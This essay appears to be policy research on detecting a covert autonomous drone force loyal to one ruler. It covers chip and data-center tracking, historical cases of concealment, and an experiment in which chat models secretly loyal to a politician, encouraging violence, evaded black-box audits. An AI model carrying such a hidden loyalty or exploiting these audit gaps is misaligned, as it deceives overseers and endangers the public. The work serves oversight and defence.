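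Explosives would be the hardest trace to explain innocently. Mining companies use enormous quantities, but mainly bulky mixtures based on ammonium nitrate. Military warheads generally use more powerful compounds made at a small number of plants. If each drone carries one kilogram of explosive, 1,000 drones need one metric ton and 100,000 need 100 metric tons. An army could take one ton from its existing stocks, and the only trace might be a gap between its ammunition records and what its troops had fired. An auditor with access to the depots could find that gap. Taking 100 tons would leave a much larger gap, or the army would need new production.

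### Testing and storage

ICRAC expected testing to expose secret autonomous weapons. A builder cannot avoid trials by keeping the force small, because a new design needs about the same number whether he wants a thousand copies or a hundred thousand. But the trials may look ordinary if the army already flies drones at a range, and observers outside the range cannot tell whether anyone gave approval before a machine fired.

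Radio emissions may not help much in detecting such a force either. Most drones exchange commands and video with an operator by radio, and commercial satellites can now locate many kinds of transmitter from orbit. But a machine that navigates and chooses targets on its own needs to transmit far less, which makes it harder to detect this way. In Ukraine, both armies also fly drones that receive commands through a thin optical fiber, which gives off almost no radio signal.

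Drones take little room to store. If a boxed drone occupies 0.075 cubic meters, a 12-meter shipping container, with about 67 cubic meters of interior space, holds about 800 after allowing for wasted space. A thousand drones fit in two containers, and a hundred thousand fit in 125. Armies usually keep explosives in widely spaced, earth-covered bunkers that analysts can recognize in satellite images, but a country with an army already has plenty of these.

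Ukraine showed in 2025 that a small force can escape notice. On June 1 its security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in wooden cabins on the backs of trucks. According to President Volodymyr Zelensky, the operation took about 18 months to prepare, much of it inside Russia. The truck drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. Human pilots controlled the drones remotely, so this was not an automated force. But Russia's security services, which watch the country's population closely, apparently missed the preparations. A ruler hiding a similar number of drones in his own country would have his security services on his side.

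### How outsiders followed the Alabuga plant

Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian-made Shahed drones in September 2022. It soon arranged to build its own version at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. Outsiders learned of the project in stages:

| Date | Evidence | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Officials with access to intelligence spoke to the Washington Post | Iran had agreed to help Russia make the drones on Russian soil |
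| February 2023 | Foreign officials spoke to the Wall Street Journal | The site, and a plan for at least 6,000 drones |
| June 2023 | The White House released a satellite picture | The buildings that would probably house the factory |
| July–August 2023 | Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined wrecked drones in Kyiv | Russia was already making its own version |
| August 2023 | The Washington Post published leaked factory documents | The production schedule, suppliers and problems |

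The Post reported the agreement within weeks of its conclusion, and the location became public about three months later. By contrast, outsiders took years to understand Dimona and Biopreparat.

The leaked documents came from someone who worked on the project and opposed the war. They showed that the managers had tried to hide its purpose even in their own paperwork, where drones were "boats", explosives were "bumpers" and Iran was sometimes "Ireland". David Albright's institute, ISIS, helped analyze the documents and later used satellite pictures to follow construction at the site. An inventory among the papers indicated that Western companies had made more than 90 percent of the drone's electronic components. Investigators who took wrecked drones apart found similar parts. They could read the markings on a chip, ask the maker where it had sold that batch, and look for the middlemen in trade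 records.

The factory kept operating after it was discovered. Western governments imposed sanctions, and Ukraine attacked the site with a long-range drone in April 2024. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that the plant had made more than twice as many drones in the first nine months of 2024 as in all of 2023. By July 2025 the Russian military's television channel was showing the production line.

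Alabuga is encouraging evidence that outsiders can find a large drone factory, but many things helped them. Several intelligence services were already watching Russia because of the war, and Russia was negotiating with a foreign government whose messages they could try to intercept. Russia's drones also fell on Ukrainian cities, where people could collect the pieces. A ruler who kept his drones in storage would leave no wreckage to examine until he used them. None of the evidence was about who could command the drones, because nobody had a reason to ask.

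### How small a data center can outsiders find?

An automated force also needs computing power to train the software that guides the machines, and perhaps to direct them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed international rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Much of the research on checking compliance with AI agreements focuses on chips and data centers instead.

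Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maps AI data centers. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish these centers from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The researchers also read permits, because diesel generators usually need one for air quality. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the same combination of satellite pictures and local legal documents. An online proposal, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, would add job advertisements, water use and requests for grid connections, and link all this evidence to reveal hidden construction.

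These methods work best on very large sites. Epoch AI lists 96 data centers with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, the largest of which draws more than 1,000 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what happens as a site gets smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

| Computing capacity | Power | Cooling that an outsider might see |
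|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of towers on such a small building is suspicious. A data center with a tenth of that computing capacity has no cooling towers to detect.

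The 10-megawatt limit comes from an experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller data centers than his program could.

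Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do Bitcoin miners and some factories. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An investigator could visit a few hundred suspicious sites but could hardly visit 30,000.

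All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Some large data centers are hard to analyze even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips.

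Researchers have also located a growing share of the world's AI computing. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had found the sites of about 15 percent of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The first figure counts chips and the second measures computing capacity, so they can't be compared precisely. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and says it may miss many smaller than 100 megawatts.

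Finding a data center does not show what it is for. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site, let alone what software is running there.

### Following the chips

Chips may be easier to track than buildings because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need. Researchers can trace the chips from production and sales to the buyers.

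Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million chips would fill a hundred data centers of 10,000 chips each, enough for many secret projects of moderate size.

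Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing even when a powerful government is looking for them. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median. In one case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert AI technology to China.

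C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data and government records to identify diverted chips, and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. It highlights Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. Trade records identified the importer, but the company's ownership remained unclear.

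Outsiders are similarly unsure how much computing China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese users rent remotely, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A military project that used 10,000 would be too small to show up in this estimate, because the range is 300 times as wide.

Purchase documents can reveal a buyer's purpose more directly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's military published over three years. WireScreen, a company that sells such data, found a $55 million computing cluster for a military university, and also a cyber unit that asked for password-cracking software. The cyber unit's request made clear what it wanted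 the chips for. But governments publish such notices voluntarily, and presumably leave out whatever they most want to hide.

### How much computing could a state divert?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how much computing a determined state could hide. Its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement in which the United States and China allow only licensed customers to have AI chips and inspect each other for compliance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centers and the rest can be traced through sales records.

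The project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much of the world's AI computing China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming a well-run effort to divert chips that begins a year before the agreement. Its 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. In the scenario, the world total is about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one version of the story, the secret project has about 500,000.

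These numbers depend heavily on judgment, and the project's members disagreed about them. They also assume that the United States competently carries out an ambitious inspection plan. No agreement for such inspections exists, so a state could probably divert more today. The phrase "unambiguous evidence" matters too, because American agencies might have strong suspicions long before they had proof.

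The estimate concerns a secret attempt to build the world's most advanced AI, which would be severely handicapped even with 500,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. A ruler who wanted obedient drones might need very little of that computing power.

### Why existing models need far less computing

Training a large AI model from the beginning takes far more computing than modifying one that already exists. A common approximation for the number of operations is

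C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of data it learns from.

If an H100 chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a large training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 10,000 of these chips busy for about 290 days. Adjusting an existing model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of new data would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single server with eight H100s could finish in about a day and a half.

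No satellite would find that server, and proposed AI agreements would probably not cover it. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and groups of more than 16 H100s. The example falls below both limits. A model that steers a drone toward a target can have far fewer than 70 billion parameters and run on a small computer inside the drone. Once engineers have loaded the software, the force may not need a data center.

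A ruler could also use someone else's computers. WireScreen reports that a logistics branch of the Chinese military arranged to buy about $2.8 million of processing time from a commercial provider. The military sends its work to the provider's data center, so customs officers have no shipment of chips to stop. A government with openly acknowledged military data centers could run the software there and would need to keep only the work secret.

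A ruler would need more computing power to replace his engineers and managers with AI systems, as well as his soldiers, because each AI worker occupies chips while it works. If each used one H100 full-time, 5,000 of them would draw about 5 megawatts. That is still below the size that Clymer's program reliably found, though the real requirement could be several times higher or lower. Automation would reduce the number of people who could reveal the project but make its computing somewhat easier to detect.

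### Would AI workers leave anyone to talk?

Forethought argues that AI workers could replace even the people who supported a coup. The same substitution inside a secret weapons program would remove potential whistleblowers. An engineer who learns that a new batch of drones obeys only the president might go to a journalist or a judge, as the Alabuga employee went to the Washington Post, but an AI system trained to be loyal to the president would not.

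Automation would weaken one of the main ways of finding secret projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check that states follow rules on large-scale AI, and three of them depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could set up whistleblower programs soon because they need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues point out that the success of these programs depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. Automation would leave fewer accomplices, and a ruler could choose the most loyal for the remaining jobs.

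The obvious objection to building an automated force in secret is that many people would help make the machines. Miners dig the lithium for the batteries, factory workers wind the motors, truck drivers deliver the parts, electricians connect the assembly plant to the grid, and guards stand at its gate. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies that might automate their research in secret, lists similar objections, including that huge demands for computing and energy are hard to hide.

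Alabuga supports this reply, because a factory that has to recruit hundreds of people in a hurry will struggle to keep them all quiet. The factory was short of workers and recruited abroad. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that about 200 young African women had come to work there, many after seeing social media advertisements for a work-study program. Some told reporters they had not known they would be making weapons.

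But the reply holds much better for a force's existence than for its purpose. The African recruits could describe a drone factory, and a truck driver could give its address, but neither would know whose orders the drones would follow. The few people who write the command software and hold its passwords would know, and AI systems could take over much of their work well before robots replaced miners and electricians. By the earlier leak formula, adding a thousand guards and drivers who believe they work for an ordinary arms company would hardly raise the chance that the purpose leaks.

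These workers could still prompt an investigation. If a driver reports delivering explosives to a factory that supposedly makes farm drones, a legislator can ask who ordered the explosives. Someone would then have to ask about the software, because the government could respond to the discovery by declaring the weapons factory.

### A small force and a large one

Suppose each drone costs $2,000 and takes five hours to assemble. The table compares a force of 1,000 drones with one of 100,000 across the six kinds of signal described earlier, plus computing.

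| Signal | 1,000 drones | 100,000 drones | Does it fade with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Purchases | 4,000 motors and a ton of explosive | 400,000 motors and 100 tons of explosive | Yes |
| Sites and energy | A workshop and two shipping containers | A factory and 125 shipping containers | Yes |
| People | About three assemblers for a year | About 280 assemblers for a year, plus guards and drivers | Yes, but hardly for those who know the purpose |
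| Tests and accidents | Full trials if the design is new | The same trials, plus more practice flights and crashes | Partly |
| Silence | A few engineers change jobs | Companies and universities lose many specialists | Yes |
| Computing | Enough to train or adjust the software | About the same | Hardly |

The assembly times and prices are invented, and ground robots would cost far more. But whatever the exact figures, a smaller force would require less purchasing, storage and assembly work, roughly in proportion to its size. In a country with a big secret budget, spending might not reveal even the large force. It would cost $200 million, about a third of 1 percent of what the Pentagon requested for classified research in fiscal 2027.

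A thousand drones might be enough to seize a few buildings and a few dozen leaders in one night, if most soldiers waited to see who won, but they could not police a country of 50 million people or defeat an army determined to resist. A force that small would leave little trace in budgets or satellite pictures, so overseers would have to rely mainly on test records and on the few people who knew whose orders the drones obeyed.

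## Could the missing check be hidden inside an acknowledged program?

Suppose a parliament pays for 10,000 armed drones on the condition that none can fire until both a military commander and a civilian official have approved. The defense ministry buys them openly. The factory is where the ministry said it would be, the invoices are accurate, and foreign analysts count the right number of crates. But the software lets the drones fire on the president's order alone, without either approval.

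The ministry is hiding a property of the weapons, not the weapons themselves, so overseers could discover it only by examining a drone or talking to someone who had. Something similar may have happened with American nuclear missiles in the 1960s and 1970s, and it certainly happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

### Eight zeros

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had put locks on the Minuteman, the main American land-based nuclear missile. The locks were supposed to prevent launch crews from firing the missiles without authority by requiring a code. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) claims that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, installed the locks but set the code to 00000000. By Blair's account, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order.

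Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that the crews' checklist required them to make sure nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. When he told McNamara this in January 2004, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Air Force whether the story was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

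Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual listed 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command then removed the enable code from the launch centers so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. The 1978 manual required crews to insert an unlock code.

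The Air Force's denial could still be literally true. The 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned a switch, and that code may not have been a row of zeros. Blair relied on his own memory and that of other crew members for what the switches showed during an actual launch sequence. He was also a party to the dispute and chose which passages to quote.

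But where the code was kept matters more than its exact digits. According to the 1977 history, the command had to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability". This is strong evidence that until then a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, so the lock that McNamara considered essential would not have stopped them.

A separate rule still required two qualified people to be present, though Blair says crews often broke it by sleeping on duty. He attributes the 1977 change to the command's plan to relax that rule. To save money, it wanted to employ fewer crews and let one officer nap during a shift, so it needed a technical safeguard to replace the second officer's watch. Blair had pressed the Air Force about the locks since leaving in 1974, partly through Congress, but nothing in his account suggests that an overseer found the problem and forced the Air Force to fix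 it.

Thousands of launch officers knew how the panel worked, and the 1973 manual was unclassified. The officers had no reason to think the Secretary of Defense didn't know, so they had no reason to leak it. A visiting official could probably have learned how the panel worked by asking a lieutenant to demonstrate the launch procedure and explain where the code came from.

### Three diesel cars on the road

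In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The council hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean enough to meet the stricter American limits, and was not looking for fraud.

The engineers drove the cars through cities, on highways and up hills with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. Yet both cars met the limit when the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested them in its laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving could not by itself explain the Volkswagens' results.

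The engineers published their measurements in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but the regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognized the official test and reduced emissions properly only during the test. The federal agency put emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

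American regulators had been approving these cars since the 2009 model year. They had working instruments, but measured new cars mainly under a published laboratory procedure. The university's engineers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars in ordinary use, without seeing any of the software.

Overseers of a weapons program would find this kind of test harder to run. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen, but a legislator who wants to test a drone needs the military to provide it or a legal right to demand it. The Volkswagens also polluted on almost every trip, whereas a drone that would obey an unlawful order might not receive one until the day of a coup. Until then, its record in ordinary use would not reveal the problem.

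### Secret loyalties

If the approval requirement is ordinary code, a competent engineer can read the code and see whether it is there. But much of an AI system's behavior comes from the parameters of a neural network, which nobody can read like instructions.

Forethought says an AI system has a "secret loyalty" if someone has built it to advance the interests of one person or small group while appearing to serve its official purpose. Its main example is a fully autonomous military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Legislators can't argue about this loyalty, as they could if the robot openly obeyed the head of state, because they don't know it exists.

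Government officials or a foreign power could create a secret loyalty, but Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI companies. Suppose a company has replaced most of its developers with AI systems that obey its chief executive. He could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would help design the one after that. The company might eventually sell a secretly loyal system to the military. No employee would need to know about the loyalty, and it would be hidden from the defense ministry as well as the legislature.

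The scenario depends on the very advanced AI that Forethought assumes, and no one has found such a loyalty in a real weapon. Forethought expects armies to test autonomous weapons carefully before deploying them, but doubts that the tests would be enough if the developers were much more technically advanced than the people checking their work.

### What audits have found so far

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can detect a secret loyalty. They modified an openly available chat model, in three sizes, to favor a particular politician. If a user had extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to go ahead, even with sabotage or violence. The main versions did this in about 70 percent of suitable test conversations and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.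 Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The auditors could send the models text and read the replies, but could not look inside the models. They used five scripted techniques, the simplest of which was to ask a model directly about its loyalties. They collected 30 replies for each technique and model, and repeated this with different amounts of prior knowledge. The table gives the highest share of replies that revealed the loyalty for any combination of technique and model.

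| What the auditors knew | Highest share of revealing replies |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the circumstances that trigger this one | 0% |
| The same as in the second row, plus the politician it favors | 17% |

The experiment covered seven altered models, so the three rows of zeros represent 3,150 replies with no successes. Knowing when a model would misbehave did not help auditors who did not know whom it favored.

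The 17 percent is less discouraging than it looks because it is a share of replies, not audits: five of one model's 30 replies were revealing. Once the auditors knew the politician, direct questions produced at least two revealing replies from each of the four main models. The same techniques produced no confirmed false positives on unaltered models. An auditor of military software would also have a short list of suspects, such as the president, the defense minister and the head of the company that supplied it. Direct questions worked less well on three models whose training data contained the loyalty in more diluted form, producing one revealing reply from each of two models and none from the third.

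Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI program that conducts longer audits by itself. It could not reliably tell altered models from unaltered ones until it was given both the politician and the circumstances. Even then, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behavior in 40 percent of conversations with the smallest altered model and very similar replies in 70 percent of conversations with its unaltered counterpart. An auditor who did not compare the two could have accused an innocent developer.

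Checking the training data worked better. A second AI system read 100 random samples from each set of data and rated how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven samples rated most worrying came from that part, compared with one of three when the share was one thirty-second. The numbers are small, and probably fewer than half of the bad samples received the worst rating. But an investigator needs only one clear example to start asking questions. Lamerton and Roger warn that more careful attackers might produce data that passes this check.

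Auditors might also do better if they could examine a model's internal workings. Lamerton and Roger did not try this on their own models, but they cite earlier experiments in which researchers uncovered hidden objectives this way, including one where direct questioning had failed completely.

This is indirect evidence about weapons. The models wrote text, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the most advanced systems have. A drone's software has a narrower job, which might make odd behavior easier to notice, but auditors can't question it in English. The results still support Forethought's advice that auditors should examine the training data and the developers' code as well as the finished model. The data and code belong to the developers, so auditors need the power to demand them.

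### Checking the drone in the field

Inspectors could start by taking a drone from a unit in service, replacing its explosive with a dummy, and giving it an order that lacks one of the required approvals. If it arms itself, the check is missing. They should choose the drone themselves and arrive without notice, since the Volkswagens passed emissions tests when tested under the official procedure. This would catch a check that somebody had left out or switched off, but it would not rule out a secret loyalty that appears only under conditions the inspectors did not think to create.

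They would need the deployed software for that: its code, its neural networks and the data used to train them. They would also need proof that the version they studied is the one in the drones. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, can provide this. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. Inspectors record the hash of the version they have approved, copy the software from a drone with their own equipment, and calculate the hash again. If the two strings match, the drone contains the approved version. A hash reported by the drone itself would be much weaker evidence, because altered software might report a false one.

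A matching hash shows only that the software is the same everywhere. If the approved version contains a secret loyalty that the auditors missed, every drone will have it and still match.

Inspectors do not need to open every machine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drones have altered software. If inspectors choose 20 at random, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If they choose 60, the chance rises to 96 percent. If only five drones are altered, inspecting 60 gives a 27 percent chance of finding at least one. A ruler could therefore hide a few altered drones fairly easily, but probably not a large share of the fleet.

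These calculations apply only to the day of the inspection. A software update could change the whole fleet the next day, so inspectors would have to return, or the drones would have to reject any update that a second institution had not approved. The sampling also covers only drones that the inspectors know about, so overseers would need to watch factories and purchases for signs of a separate stock.

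The inspectors should not answer to the people who will command the weapons. If Blair is right, the officers responsible for the Minuteman locks saw them as an obstacle. Volkswagen's engineers had a similar conflict of interest, and the people who caught them worked for neither the company nor the government.

### The Pentagon's test office after 2025

The United States has an office that tests weapons independently of the officials who buy them. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after soldiers received weapons that failed in combat or should have failed their tests. The director works inside the Pentagon but reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

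In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop duties that were redundant or that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. He estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had overseen 265 weapons programs in fiscal 2024 and had 173 on its list in 2025. (The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, counts a drop from 251 to 152.)

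Sources differ on the size of the staff cut. In an August 2026 letter, critics in Congress, citing GAO, say the office went from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The posts in GAO's own table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. By either count, the cut to 30 eliminated about two-thirds of the civilian posts or more.

GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some procedures, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The reorganized office also ended its contract for the outside analysts who had managed its test data, and its staff had trouble accessing that data for about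 two months.

The test office's oversight has its largest gaps in fast-track and classified programs, where an altered weapon would be easiest to miss. The military can use the fast-track process to prototype and deploy some weapons quickly. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts as of February 2026. GAO raised the possibility that the services were using the fast track to avoid testing. It also suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee fast-track and classified programs, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for the classified ones.

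Even with its old staff, the office might not have found a missing authorization check. It mainly tests whether a weapon works in combat and how well it survives, and a drone that fires without a second approval may score very well. The office would look for the approval only if the test included it. Hegseth's cuts also showed how much the office's independence depends on the secretary it is supposed to check.

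On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to improve operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the site on August 17 and copied them to its own. It argues that the removal appears to break the law, which requires an unclassified annual report. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation from Hegseth, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

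Congress has tried to limit the damage. The defense policy law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. House and Senate negotiators also used nonbinding language in a spending agreement to express concern about the cuts. They provided $336 million for Pentagon testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

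GAO examined, among other changes, the loss of the office's senior deputy directors, whose rank had helped it deal with military leaders on more equal terms. The House's defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on these posts, according to the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its bill in July 2026, while Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran. Negotiators later began working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

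## If such a program were noticed, who could act, and what would help them?

Suppose an engineer in the Pentagon's test office discovers that a new batch of drones lacks an authorization check and will fire on one person's order. She cannot stop the program herself. Congress can refuse the next payment, a court can order the department to obey the law, officers can refuse to take delivery, and foreign governments can threaten sanctions, but each of them must first hear about the problem from someone they believe.

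Officers may be able to act fastest. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals from 2026, cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. But a ruler whose automated force was ready would not need to give commanders any orders they could refuse.

### Why a foreign service may keep quiet

A government that publishes an intercepted message alerts its target, which can then change its code. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal other countries' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. They think an international organization that can keep secrets could solve part of this problem by acting on intelligence without publishing it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, says that arms inspectors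 need such intelligence, although sharing it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors. But no international organization checks who commands a country's own weapons, so an intelligence service that spotted an unchecked automated force would have no such organization to tell.

A government may also hide another country's violation of a rule to protect that rule. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, model this with three states. One secretly breaks a rule, an enforcer finds out, and a third state will keep the rule if it doesn't learn of the violation but may break it too if it does. In a simplified version, the enforcer gains θ for each of the other two states that keeps the rule and loses a small amount s if it hides a violation.

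| Situation | Enforcer's payoff if it reveals | Enforcer's payoff if it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure would make the violator stop | 2θ | θ − s |
| The violator would continue, but the third state would not copy it | θ | θ − s |
| The violator would continue, and the third state would copy it | 0 | θ − s |

The enforcer does better by staying silent only in the last situation, provided θ is larger than s. Carnegie and Carson found in declassified records that American leaders followed this pattern with nuclear weapons. The leaders kept quiet about programs they thought they could not reverse and that other countries might imitate, and otherwise shared what they knew.

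This reasoning assumes the enforcer cares about the rule. No international rule says how many people must approve before a country's drones fire, so for an unchecked automated force θ may be close to zero. Carnegie and Carson note that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states, and the same would be true of a force meant for use at home. Foreign analysts might be interested in the discovery mainly as evidence that the regime had become harder to overthrow.

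A government may also keep quiet about a friendly country's program, as happened with Dimona. In the 1980s the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not have a nuclear bomb. As Newsweek Pakistan explains, Congress would have required a cutoff of military aid if it became known that Pakistan was secretly building one. The officials who knew the most about Pakistan's program therefore had a strong reason to withhold information from Congress.

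### Legislators who know but cannot say

The few members of Congress who learn the details of a waived program may not discuss them with colleagues who lack access. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained about a similar restriction in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote that he could not properly evaluate a secret surveillance program because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He released the letter only after the New York Times exposed the program in December 2005.

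The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this when he read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But each chamber can punish its own members, and officials would probably tell a member who revealed secrets as little as possible afterwards.

A member of the legislature can also hint publicly at a secret. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be angry if they knew how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was, and most people learned it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later.

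Officials can easily deny an accusation that comes without documents, as Sarney's government denied the report about Brazil's test shaft. A detailed denial may not be necessary, as when Truman withdrew his inquiry on Stimson's word. For an automated force, the best proof would be a copy of the control software or a test of one of the drones, but the accused government would hold both the software and the drones.

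### How a secret can lawfully reach Congress

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes how people in the 18 American intelligence agencies can legally warn Congress. An employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" reports it to an inspector general. An inspector general who finds the complaint credible has 14 days from receiving it to send it to the head of the agency, who has seven more days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. A warning can reach Congress in about three weeks, which would be quick enough if the force took two years to build.

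If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly. But she must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets. The person running the program may therefore learn of her complaint before Congress does. No court can review how the agency handled the complaint. In 2019, a complaint that led to President Trump's impeachment raised the question of who decides which complaints are urgent. Congress has since strengthened the process by giving inspectors general sole authority over that decision.

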